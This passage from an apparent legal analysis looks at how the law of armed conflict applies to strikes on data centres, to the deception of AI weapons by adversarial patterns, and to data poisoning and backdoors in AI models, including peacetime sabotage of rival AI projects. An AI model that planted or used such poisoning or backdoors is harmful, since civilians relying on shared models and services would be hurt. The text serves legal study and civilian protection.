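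In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes "likely war crimes". They see no sign that the buildings served military AI, and argue that even if the buildings did, the strikes might have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared hall. They also stress the possible effects on hospitals, water supplies and aid agencies.

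The first argument is stronger. Iran had to overcome the presumption that the buildings were civilian, and its stated purpose suggests that it had not. But a war crime also requires proof of what the people who ordered the strikes knew or intended, and a lack of public evidence about the buildings does not prove either. Moffet and Travers are more cautious about the US and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran, saying there is too little information about them.

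Their second argument depends on a disputed point. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a building can turn the whole building into a military objective. Moffet and Travers cite a *Tallinn Manual* rule about cyber operations that damage a mostly civilian data centre when a narrower operation could have reached the military servers, so the rule applies more directly to an attacker using software than to one using drones. A planner who could disable only the army's accounts would find it hard to justify shutting down the region.

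SMEX, the Lebanese digital rights group, holds that data centres should never be lawful targets. The treaty definition contains no such exemption, and SMEX itself urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres "do not become lawful targets". Separating customers by software may not prevent this. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, warn that military and civilian data separated this way can still share the same machines, which gives an attacker an argument for hitting them.

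#### Shared models and datasets

A model or dataset can be a military objective only if the law treats data as an object. Otherwise, only the servers and the building can be. If data is an object, the adviser can assess each file separately. The army's copy of a base model would probably be a military objective, while a payments firm's copy of the same model would not. Treating data as an object therefore protects more civilian property and defines the lawful target more precisely.

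The developer's master copy is the difficult case because corrupting it would affect the next version sent to the army and to every civilian customer. A defence contract alone does not make the master copy a military objective, just as Amazon's contract does not make every Amazon building one. If the developer is preparing that copy for military use, that intended use might make it a military objective. Even then, the attacker would have to consider the prohibition on methods whose effects nobody can limit.

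### Whether the expected harm is excessive

Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available beforehand. The advantage has to be military, so damage to the enemy's economy or morale does not count towards it.

The civilian harm to be weighed covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says an attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect, including harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. Most military manuals agree or set no narrower limit. The exception is the US manual, which describes the assessment as generally limited to immediate or direct harm. However, the United States accepted in a submission to the United Nations that indirect effects matter when deciding whether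 a cyber operation is an attack.

#### Inconvenience and injury

The Tallinn experts agreed that inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear do not count when civilian harm is weighed. Klonowska and Schmitt apply this to people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts. An attacker could leave that disruption out of the calculation unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Losing a critical medical service would count if it foreseeably damaged patients' health.

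The length and timing of an outage matter legally. A migrant worker who cannot send wages home for an afternoon is inconvenienced, but a two-week outage may cause injury if the family cannot buy food. Attackers are responsible for foreseeing only what is reasonably foreseeable, and cloud providers' secrecy about their customers limits what attackers can foresee. But a planner who knows that a cloud region hosts hospital systems can foresee harm to patients without knowing which hospitals use it.

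The law is unsettled on whether loss of function counts as damage when civilian harm is weighed, just as it is on whether loss of function makes an operation an attack. A state that accepts loss of function in defining an attack has good reason to count it as civilian damage too. Otherwise, it would treat disabling an enemy server as violent enough to be an attack, but disabling a hospital's server in the same operation as no damage.

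#### Lost data and civilian parts of a shared building

Biggio and Kastelic show how much the legal status of data matters, even when an operation is clearly an attack. In their first scenario, malware in a power grid is expected to start fires in two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security data. Planners count the burnt buildings and servers under both the restrictive and expansive readings, but they count the destroyed social security records only under the expansive one. The difference could be large, because an agency can buy new servers within months but may never reconstruct the records.

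The same problem arises with the data that Amazon could not recover after the strikes in the Gulf. If data is not an object, the law counts only the physical consequences of its permanent loss, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug because their medical history is gone.

States also disagree about whether to count damage to civilian property inside a target. Klonowska and Schmitt report that the United States and Israel treat all of an indivisible building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian servers inside it. The ICRC would count damage to every server that the attacker can identify as purely civilian. Under both views, the attacker has to count people outside the building who are foreseeably killed or injured because it stopped working.

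#### Harm in states outside the conflict

Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 28* describes a case where most of the civilian harm would fall on a third country. State A, at war with State B, writes self-spreading malware to wreck the computer consoles of B's military command system. The malware uses a flaw that civilian consoles share. The programmers add a restriction to stop it from activating elsewhere, but they still see a moderate chance that the restriction will fail. If it fails, the malware will ruin one university console in B and many more in State C, which is not in the war. The programmers also expect large financial losses and minor disruption from lost connections.

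The operation is an attack even under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test, because the consoles would need replacing. The command system is plainly a military objective. It is harder to say whether the proportionality calculation should include the consoles in C. One approach counts only harm in the countries at war, partly because the proportionality rule tolerates some civilian harm and would otherwise apply in a neutral country. The other counts foreseeable harm wherever it occurs, because the rule has no geographical limit. The Toolkit finds more support for the second approach.

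The Toolkit then adds up the consoles in both countries. The financial losses are not themselves damage, but they affect how much weight the consoles deserve, because losing a console that many people depend on is worse than losing an idle one. It weighs this harm against a large military advantage, since B needs the command system to coordinate its forces, and concludes, with some hesitation, that the harm would not be excessive.

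The operation would probably still be unlawful under the law of neutrality, a separate body of rules that protects states outside an international armed conflict. France, Switzerland and Romania hold that belligerents must avoid harmful effects on a neutral state's digital infrastructure. The Tallinn experts would decide case by case and tolerate trivial effects, while Israel doubts whether the rule that neutral territory is inviolable applies in cyberspace. The Toolkit treats the harm in C as foreseeable and more than trivial, and therefore as a likely breach.

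A poisoned base model would be harder to judge than this malware. State A at least knows which consoles have the flaw and roughly where they are, but someone who corrupts a public model cannot predict where firms will download it, and so cannot estimate the total harm or which neutral states it will reach.

### One cloud outage under the narrow and broad readings

Suppose an army's opponent uses software to shut down a cloud region for three days. The region runs the army's planning tool and a hospital's scheduling system, and holds the only copy of a town's tax records. The opponent expects the shutdown to erase the tax records, delay about 130 routine hospital appointments, and disable fraud checks at a payments firm in a neutral country. It expects no deaths, injuries or damaged equipment.

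The narrow reading requires physical harm for an operation to count as an attack, and it does not treat data as an object. The broad reading also counts loss of function as harm at every stage of the legal analysis, and it treats data as an object.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an attack? | No, because nobody expects physical harm | Yes, because the region stops providing its service |
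| Are the tax records an object? | No | Yes, and a civilian one |
| What is the military objective? | The servers and building, if the army's tool runs there, although the rules on attacks do not apply | The army's tool and data, and the hardware they run on, but not the civilian data |
| Is the harm excessive? | The proportionality rule does not apply, but constant care and the protection of medical services do | Planners must weigh the lost records, scheduling and fraud checks against the military advantage |

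Under the narrow reading, the shutdown is not an attack, so the attacker does not have to weigh proportionality, however many people the outage affects. The broad reading requires that weighing but does not necessarily forbid the shutdown. If the tool is coordinating an offensive that starts tomorrow, disabling it for three days could give the attacker a large advantage. If the army can move the tool to another region within an hour, the advantage is small and the permanent loss of the tax records is hard to justify.

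If the planners learn that the hospital's emergency department uses the same system, and they expect two patients to die, then under both readings the shutdown becomes an attack and the planners must weigh the deaths. The readings still differ on the tax records, which the narrow reading leaves out, and on the lost scheduling and fraud checks. The neutral country's complaint is separate in either case and depends on whether the effect on the payments firm is more than trivial.

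Even a state that takes the narrow view must therefore apply the proportionality rule, because two deaths are expected. Its legal adviser cannot decide whether the shutdown is an attack without knowing what the hospital uses the region for.

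## Who is responsible when tampering works through another party's system or begins in peacetime

In the cloud example, the army that shuts down the region causes the harm itself, so it is clear whose conduct to judge. Responsibility is harder to assign when one army tricks another army's weapon into firing on civilians, because each can say the other carried out the attack. It is also harder to assign when someone poisons training data years before a war, because IHL did not yet apply at the time.

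### A deceived weapon at a market

Kwik illustrates the first problem with an invented case in a 2024 post for the Lieber Institute. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, arranges for a vendor to hand out turtle figurines at the Friday market. The shells carry a pattern that makes the guns' software misidentify the figurines as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers on their way home. After the public outcry, Alpha withdraws all its sentry guns, which benefits Beta militarily.

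Beta can say that it only gave away figurines and that Alpha's guns did the shooting. Alpha can say that the guns had never before mistaken a villager for a soldier, and that no human could have spotted the pattern. Who counts as the attacker also matters before the shooting, because only the attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If each side believes the other is the attacker, neither will weigh them.

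Under the traditional view, Alpha, not Beta, attacked the villagers. Deceiving an enemy is normally a lawful ruse, and the side that drops a bomb is still the attacker if a trick makes it miss. This seems wrong when the deceiver chose the victims, so several lawyers have tried to define when responsibility should shift to the deceiver.

### Partial control under the Oslo Manual

The Oslo Manual (2020) is a non-binding statement of the law by experts. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its later use, to a degree that depends on how much control they have and how long they keep it. A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and flies it into a school is therefore the attacker.

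Beta never controlled the sentry guns in that way. The manual's commentary also covers partial control, which Kwik divides into three situations:

1. The intruder knowingly or intentionally makes the system fire at a target, or a category of targets, of the intruder's choice. Responsibility passes to the intruder.
2. The intruder intends the system to fire at civilians or to fire indiscriminately. Responsibility again passes to the intruder.
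3. The intruder does not intend indiscriminate fire but can foresee it. The intruder may then breach the duties to take constant care and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Kwik infers that the attacker's duties stay with the deployer, the party that operates the system.

If both sides are still fighting for control of the weapon when it hits civilians, it may be impossible to hold either responsible, according to the manual.

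Beta would be responsible because it wanted the guns to shoot villagers. But two intruders who caused the same indiscriminate fire could have different duties if one intended it and the other only foresaw it.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, also treats the intruder's state of mind as decisive. He uses the term "parry" for redirecting violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. In his view, someone who parries does not take on an attacker's duties, because they are not using the munition as their own weapon. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he writes that it may be difficult to call mere deflection an attack. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to harm the state that fired it. He expects many cases between these two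 to be hard to classify.

Lawyers have analysed redirected missiles in more detail than deceived AI. In *Scenario 27* of CCDCOE's Cyber Law Toolkit, State B hacks a missile that State A has fired and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in A. The Toolkit classes this as an unlawful attack by B, even though B was trying to save its own civilians. Van Benthem (2021) likewise argues in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* that sending a missile back at the adversary is an attack.

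The Toolkit reaches a different result when B diverts a missile onto a neighbourhood in its own territory. Because an attack has to be "against the adversary", B has not carried out an attack, although it may have violated its own people's right to life. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a defending army will often deceive enemy drones over its own towns. If the Toolkit is right, that army would not have to assess proportionality, even if it expected the drones to hit a bus full of its own civilians.

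### Kwik's five aims of deception

Kwik's 2024 framework sorts deceptions by what the deceiver wants and knows. A false positive makes a system detect a target where there is none, and a false negative makes it miss a real one. Kwik calls a false positive "agnostic" if the deceiver is indifferent to what the system hits.

| Aim | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | A tank fires on its own side's tanks | Yes |
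| Civilian false positive | Sentry guns fire on villagers with figurines | Yes |
| Indifferent false positive | Drones waste their shots on anything except the deceiver's forces | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | An armed robot fails to recognise the deceiver's soldiers | No, unless one accepts that serious interference with military operations is enough |
| Random loss of accuracy | A weapon makes more mistakes of every kind | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

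Making an enemy's tanks fire on each other can be lawful, but a party that does this has all the duties of an attacker. It must check that the tanks' targets are lawful, call off the deception if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and reduce the risk where it can, for example by waiting until few civilians are nearby. Deliberately turning a weapon on civilians is prohibited outright and may be a war crime.

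Kwik thinks false negatives add little risk for civilians because they make the deceived system less violent. That is true of a sentry gun, but it is less convincing for an air defence system that protects a city, because people may die if the system fails to recognise an incoming missile.

False negatives can also break other rules. For example, soldiers might wear a pattern that makes an enemy system label them as Red Cross staff. Gaining an advantage by feigning protected status is called perfidy, and it endangers real aid workers because armies stop trusting the signs that protect them. Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be deceived in the legal sense, so fooling an autonomous weapon would not be perfidy, while fooling its operator might be. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) revisits the subject with the example of an AI surveillance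 system that flags a convoy at dusk.

### A deceiver who only wants wasted shots

The approaches differ most when the deceiver doesn't care what the weapon hits. Suppose a defending army wants the enemy's drones to use up their missiles, so it sets up patterns that make the drones detect tanks where there are none.

Boothby would probably call this a parry and leave the attacker's duties with the drones' owner. The result is the same under the Oslo Manual if the defenders merely foresee indiscriminate fire. Under Kwik's test, the result depends on where this happens. The defenders have little reason to expect civilian deaths in an empty field, but in a town they can foresee that some missiles will hit civilians, so setting up the patterns there is itself an attack. They must then consider whether the attack is indiscriminate and do what they can to reduce the risk.

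Kwik goes further than the manual because even a careful deployer often cannot detect such a pattern before the weapon fires. If the deceiver has no duty to consider the civilians, perhaps nobody can protect them. This is a good argument in the town example. Kwik's framework does not excuse the deployer either for choosing to use a weapon that patterns could fool.

It is unsettled how likely harm must be to count as foreseeable. In Kwik's example, poisoning makes a weapon more likely to fire, but the deployer will not use the weapon for another month and will decide where to use it. Kwik considers the harm too uncertain to require a proportionality calculation, though the poisoner might still breach the duty of constant care. Poisoning is therefore less likely to count as an attack than using a backdoor, which lets the intruder choose when and where the error happens. The harm from a random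 loss of accuracy is often just as hard to predict. But someone who makes a convoy's defensive guns less accurate specifically in cities can expect the guns to shoot civilians.

Under Kwik's test, the less a poisoner can predict the effects, the less likely the poisoning is to count as an attack. The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies only to attacks, so someone who corrupts a public dataset might avoid a rule against uncontrollable methods because the effects are so hard to predict. The word "reasonably" limits this, since a poisoner should not be able to avoid responsibility by choosing not to consider the likely effects. Even so, the test gives civilians more protection from a deceptive pattern in a town square than from a corrupted dataset that could affect far more of them.

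AI decision-support systems put another person between the tampering and the harm. In the earlier example, forged reports made a power station look like a command post, and a commander approved the strike. Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the corrupted advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee this. The framework does not specify how to combine the two answers. It is also hard to apply to swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves, because both the owner and the deceiver may be unable to predict how the swarm will react to false messages.

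Any test based on knowledge and intent is hard to apply after an attack. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the method, since someone who controls exactly what a backdoor does and when probably wanted the result. The deployer has the damaged system and its records, so it may be the only party that can do this analysis. But it also has an interest in blaming the enemy, and the enemy may already have removed the pattern.

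### Duties that stay with the deployer

The deployer keeps some duties even when the deceiver is legally the attacker. It must take constant care to spare civilians, and it must protect those under its control from the dangers of military operations, including the danger that an opponent compromises the deployer's systems. According to Kwik, these duties require the deployer to monitor its systems, make them resilient and intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians. For example, once Alpha sees its guns shooting villagers, it must stop the guns, regardless of who supplied the figurines.

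If the deployer is the attacker, it also has the full duties of verification, proportionality and precaution, and a violation by the enemy does not release it from them. The deceiver must still respect distinction and take constant care, so it may not use a trick that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

The deployer is responsible only for tampering that it could foresee and identify. In Kwik's comparison, an army that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is much easier to blame than one that takes every reasonable step and still misses a sophisticated backdoor. The Toolkit supports a similar duty to secure missiles against hacking as far as feasible, but acknowledges that no explicit state practice yet confirms it.

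### Data poisoned years before a war

Everything so far assumes that the tampering happens during a war. White expects states to do most of their data poisoning in peacetime, and argues in Articles of War (January 2026) that harm in a later war does not bring the earlier act under IHL. Suppose a state corrupts a public map dataset in 2027 and goes to war with a neighbour in 2031. The neighbour's planning tool then mistakes a village for a depot, and its army fires artillery at the village. On White's view, IHL governs the neighbour's decision to fire but not the poisoning that misled it.

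The gap is narrower for backdoors, because a poisoner who displays the trigger during the war commits a new act, and Kwik's test can apply to it. A general corruption of the maps needs no further act by the poisoner. White does not make the argument, but a lawyer could perhaps argue that once war begins and a state can foresee harm to civilians, the duty of constant care requires it to disable or disclose a fault it planted earlier.

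White instead proposes using the Martens Clause as a principle of restraint before a conflict begins. The clause, which has appeared in treaties on the laws of war since 1899, says that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases the treaties do not cover. A lawyer would then ask whether corrupting the data is compatible with basic humanitarian principles, given how foreseeable the harm is, how essential the affected systems are, and whether anyone can control or reverse the damage. Poisoning data behind a medical system would be much harder to justify on all three counts than corrupting radar recordings that only one army uses.

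The standard objection is that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict, so it has no more force in peacetime than the rules it supplements. White replies that the clause refers to "cases not covered" and does not mention war as such, and that the International Court of Justice used it to reason about nuclear weapons. The reply is not very strong, because the court was considering the use of those weapons, and the treaties containing the clause are about war. White accepts that lawyers disagree about what the clause means, and that applying it in peacetime would not produce detailed rules or solve the problems of attribution and enforcement. At present, applying the clause in peacetime is better understood as a proposal for developing the law than as a rule a victim could rely on.

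### The peacetime rules that do apply

States still have legal duties to each other in peacetime, but these duties mostly protect governments. The American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examined these duties in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), using US operations against the data China uses to develop AI as an example. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. They also find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect.

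The rule against intervention is a more likely obstacle. A state breaks it by coercing another state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that the intended outcome matters more than the act of corrupting data. Poisoning a model could be coercive if the aim is to force a government to change its policy, but might not be if the aim is only to slow the government's research. Because the test concerns a government's freedom to choose, it can miss harm to civilians. For example, an operation that accidentally sent ambulances to the wrong addresses would not be coercive merely because patients suffered.

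Sovereignty might offer broader protection, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* explains that states and lawyers disagree about whether it is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle behind other rules. Even if it is a rule, it is hard to apply to poisoning, because someone who posts false documents on a website in their own country, and whose documents a foreign developer later collects, has not entered the territory or computers of the developer's state.

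Human rights law protects individuals, and White thinks it may restrict poisoning that foreseeably affects civilian systems. But states generally owe these protections to people in their territory or under their control, and a patient in another country may not fall into either group. The patient would also have to show which state poisoned the data and connect that act to a particular injury, which could be close to impossible after several years and rounds of retraining.

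Conti's proposal for covert US poisoning, published by the Lieber Institute, relies on this legal freedom in peacetime. Conti argues that poisoning can qualify as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress. These domestic safeguards do not settle whether international law permits the operation. Conti would also apply distinction, proportionality and necessity, but as policy, because they do not legally bind the planners in peacetime.

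Conti recognises that if a corrupted system harms civilians, the adversary might blame the United States. Conti's suggested response includes careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance. Conti also expects that adversaries may keep using corrupted systems that can still cause destruction, and counts the systems' poorer performance as a benefit. In wartime, that expectation would be good evidence that the poisoner foresaw the harm. If the operation took place in peacetime, its secrecy would make the victims less likely to ever learn who was responsible.

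### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

Some strategists expect peacetime sabotage to become a normal part of competition over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and could endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect rivals to see either prospect as a threat to their survival and disable the project first, so no state that knows this should risk an all-out attempt to build it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

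After spying on an AI project, a rival might escalate to secretly tampering with the project's training data or model. It might then openly use cyberattacks to disable the data centre's cooling or nearby power plants, and finally strike the buildings physically. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid resorting to such strikes. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because states could not verify it, and they reject a race by one state for a monopoly because it would provoke the others.

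They propose two measures that could spare civilians. The first is to build large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would protect people in cities from explosions and fires but would not help those who depend on a data centre's services or share its electricity supply. A thinly populated region may also have few other power plants to take over if one fails.

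The second measure is to use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. This would be difficult without inspections because, as Buzatu argues, an outsider generally can't tell which algorithms a site is running. One site may also do both kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report whether it is following the rules without revealing its secrets, but they call this speculative.

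Neither measure deals with poisoned training data, which can reach other developers and the project's own civilian customers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even without tampering, which helps saboteurs hide. This unpredictability also makes it hard for saboteurs to know what effect they have had. A saboteur who wants a model to perform poorly may instead produce one that passes its tests and later fails in a hospital.

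The strategy's legal status depends on the method. Under Corn and Jensen's analysis, secretly poisoning a project's data would probably not be a use of force. It might still be unlawful intervention, because the threat is meant to stop another state from pursuing a policy it has chosen. That aim looks more coercive than Conti's plan to make an enemy's weapons less reliable. A cyberattack that physically damaged a power plant could well be a use of force, and it might start an armed conflict. If it did, IHL would apply, and planners would have to consider the patients and households who would lose power.

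Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a blackout is a small harm compared with losing control of a superintelligence. That would be a strong moral argument if the sabotage were likely to prevent the disaster. It is harder to use in a proportionality assessment, which requires a concrete and direct military advantage, because the disaster might never happen and the rival might resume the project elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not estimate how many people would lose electricity or digital services, so a planner would have to do so for each data centre and power plant.

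## Precautions that limit the spread

The attacker, the army that runs the targeted system, and the civilian operators who share parts of it can all limit how far the harm spreads. The attacker's choices matter most because some effects can't be stopped once the operation has begun.

### What a planner can build into an operation

A planner can choose effects that the attacker can undo. In 2010, the computer scientist Neil Rowe of the US Naval Postgraduate School proposed encrypting an enemy's data and handing over the key after the fighting, instead of deleting the data. If a cloud region held the only copy of a town's tax records, the town would then lose access to them temporarily instead of permanently. The military disadvantage is that the enemy may also recover sooner. The method fails if the attacker loses the key or refuses to hand it over, and it doesn't help a patient who needs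 the data in the meantime.

Limiting how long an outage lasts reduces the backlog staff must clear afterwards. Choosing when it happens can also reduce the harm. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the Berlin think tank Interface, notes that people in Rome might cope with a power cut in mild weather, while the same cut could endanger lives in Kyiv during a hard frost. However, an attacker who waits for a safer moment may lose the element of surprise. A time limit also fails if the machines don't restart when the attacker stops, as happened with many of the Viasat modems.

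Verifying the target prevents strikes on systems that have no military use. But to find out what else runs on a shared cloud, an attacker may have to break into the civilian systems it wants to spare. This takes time and risks exposing the operation, and what the attacker learns may soon be out of date because providers move workloads between data centers.

An attacker can call off an operation only while still controlling it. Someone can switch off a jammer, but self-spreading malware needs a stop mechanism that its developers built in beforehand. WannaCry, malware that the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, had one, whether or not its developers meant it as a safeguard. It shut down on any computer where it got a reply from a certain web address, which was unregistered when the outbreak began in May 2017. A British researcher registered the address that day, which largely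 stopped the spread. By then, the malware had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, and stopping it did not restore their files.

### Stuxnet's target check

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-known example of malware with a narrow target. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It copied itself between Windows computers, partly through USB sticks, to reach equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that had no internet connection. Before causing damage, it checked for particular Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, running at speeds typical of centrifuges. If it didn't find them, the destructive part stayed inactive. The developers also programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

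By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, around 60% of them in Iran. Outside analysts estimate that the malware broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and no other plant is known to have suffered physical damage. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network and reported no harm.

The check therefore limited the physical damage but not the spread. Companies outside Iran still had to find and remove the code. Huskaj (2025), in *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, writes that the unintended global spread increased fears of escalation and led many states to speed up their own offensive programmes. The precision also had disadvantages for the attackers. They needed detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment, and the conditions in the code later helped investigators identify the plant.

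Stuxnet, which attacked industrial controllers rather than AI, ran on the victim's machine, so it could examine the equipment and do nothing if it was not the target. A similar check could work for malware that shuts down an AI system. Corrupted data that anyone can download has no simple equivalent, because a file such as a map cannot run a check, and a port's training software will learn from it in the same way as an army's.

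The only dependable precaution with a public dataset is not to poison it. A backdoor's trigger comes closest to limiting the harm, but it depends on the input a model receives rather than on who owns the model, so civilian users can set it off too. The attacker also can't reliably end the attack, because deleting the original file does not remove the data from archives or undo its effects on models already trained on it. An attacker could instead corrupt a dataset that only the army uses, but this would probably require an insider.

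### Keeping military AI away from civilian services

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I limits where an army may run its own AI. "To the maximum extent feasible", parties must try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. The first two duties suit barracks and ammunition depots better than computing, because a data centre in an empty desert may still hold the records of every hospital in the country. The last duty is therefore the most useful for cloud services.

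States outside the Protocol have a similar duty under customary law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* interprets this duty as requiring states to separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems. However, Just Security explains that whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on how it would affect the success of military operations. An army that considers a commercial cloud essential can therefore argue that leaving it isn't feasible.

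Klonowska and Schmitt describe three degrees of separation in that analysis:

- An army can stay out of data centres that serve civilians.
- It can use commercial technology on separate hardware, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon.
- If it has to share, it can choose sites that do not support critical services such as health care and banking.

Sharing selectively is probably the easiest of these precautions, but the provider would have to tell the army something about its other customers. In its July 2026 working paper, the ICRC asks states to separate military and civilian systems physically or technically as far as feasible. Zhou treats this separation as peacetime work, which makes sense because moving an army's computing during a war would be slow and risky.

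#### South Korea's defence data centre

South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a dedicated Defense Integrated Data Center. Just Security credits this separation with sparing civilian data and services when North Korea attacked the centre in 2017. (Press reports date the intrusion to September 2016 and the disclosure of its details to 2017.)

The case is weaker evidence than it looks. The hackers reportedly copied 235 gigabytes of documents, including war plans. That theft might not have stopped a hospital's software even if the software had run in the same building. Investigators reportedly also found that someone had left the military's internal network connected to the internet, and a separate building gives little protection if the networks are connected.

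A dedicated centre's equipment can also become outdated. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Replacement of Aging Equipment and Intelligent SW-Centered Operation*, a group led by the telecoms company KT signed a contract in September 2022 to replace pre-2015 equipment at the centre. One smaller firm's share of the rebuild was worth about 16.4 billion won, according to the newspaper's *Cowiver Wins Contract for Next-Generation Intelligent SDDC-Based Defense Integrated Data Center*.

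Military and civilian systems can also share data even when they run on separate computers. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* describes a plan to share extensive military data with defence firms so that they can develop AI weapons faster. If those firms also sell civilian products, corrupted data could reach civilians even if an outage at the defence centre would not affect them.

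#### The case for commercial clouds

Armed forces have good reasons to want commercial clouds. Israel has argued that the large technology companies offer processors and storage that a state's own data centres can't match. Buzatu, who favours separation, accepts that commercial providers can often supply more advanced computing faster. Akhand makes a similar case for South Korea in *Strengthening South Korea's national security by adopting the cloud* (2025), citing the cloud's ability to adapt to varying workloads.

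Spreading data and systems across several sites can also make them more resilient. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to clouds abroad. Early in the war, a Russian missile hit a government data centre, but much of the data was already safe elsewhere. A fire at a civilian government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 showed the danger of concentrating systems at one site. It damaged 709 information systems, and the government later moved 14 of them to a cloud run with private companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Begins Full-Scale Operation of Integrated Information System Management*.

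These arguments strongly support using modern equipment and keeping copies in several places, but give much weaker support for running an army's targeting software in the same data halls as a hospital's records. A commercial provider can build regions reserved for an army, and Edaily reports that South Korean cloud firms regard closed and dedicated networks as critical for defence work. In a reserved region, the army would pay more and have less spare capacity in an emergency. It would also give its opponent a more obvious lawful target, which may be why some commanders would prefer to share facilities with civilians.

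Separating military and civilian systems mainly limits the harm from outages. If an army and a hospital both adapted the same poisoned base model, running it in different buildings would not protect either of them from the poisoning.

### Precautions for civilian operators

#### Checking where data came from

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cyber agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations record the provenance of data, meaning where the data came from and who changed them, and use digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.

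Suppose a port's map supplier publishes a hash with each update. If an intruder later replaces the file, the port's software calculates a different hash and rejects the update. The same check is useful for large web datasets because many are only lists of links, and the material behind a link can change after the publisher has checked it.

A matching hash shows only that the maps have not changed since the supplier calculated it, so the check misses any errors they already contained. Someone still has to examine the content, which is expensive for a large dataset and nearly impossible for a small clinic. The clinic has to rely on its supplier's assurances, and the supplier may be relying on someone else's.

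#### Limiting what AI can control

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, trains and circuit breakers. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. They also advise that people should remain responsible for those decisions, and that operators should be able to stop or bypass the AI without stopping the plant.

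A fixed limit outside the model can help even if nobody realises that the model is wrong. In the earlier example, a city needed 1,000 megawatts, but false temperatures lowered the forecast to 920. Even with a reserve of 50, the city was 30 megawatts short. Suppose the operator rejects any forecast more than 5% below a second forecast that uses different weather data. If the second forecast is correct, the operator will accept nothing below 950 megawatts, and the reserve can cover the remaining 50.

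The limit fails if both forecasts use the same corrupted weather service. It will also sometimes reject a correct forecast, and staff who see many false alarms may start approving everything.

#### A second supplier

A second supplier can keep a service running during an outage if the two suppliers don't depend on the same things. The Cloudflare fault in November 2025 cut off both ChatGPT and Claude, so two AI companies may not be independent enough. The customer also has to pay for spare capacity, keep its data in a form that both suppliers can use, and practise switching.

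A second supplier helps against a poisoned model or deceptive input only if its model was trained on different data or receives a different input. The customer could then compare the two models' answers, but would still have to decide which one to trust.

#### Rehearsed manual operation

Manual work is the broadest fallback because it needs no AI, but people lose skills they don't use. The agencies warn operators about this in the December 2025 document. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found evidence of it in a study of experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

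A hospital that plans to return to manual work needs to rehearse it with its current staff. Rehearsals take staff away from patients, and they cannot make up for radiologists the hospital no longer employs. Staff also won't switch to manual work until someone notices the problem, which may take months if the model is poisoned.

#### Who follows the guidance

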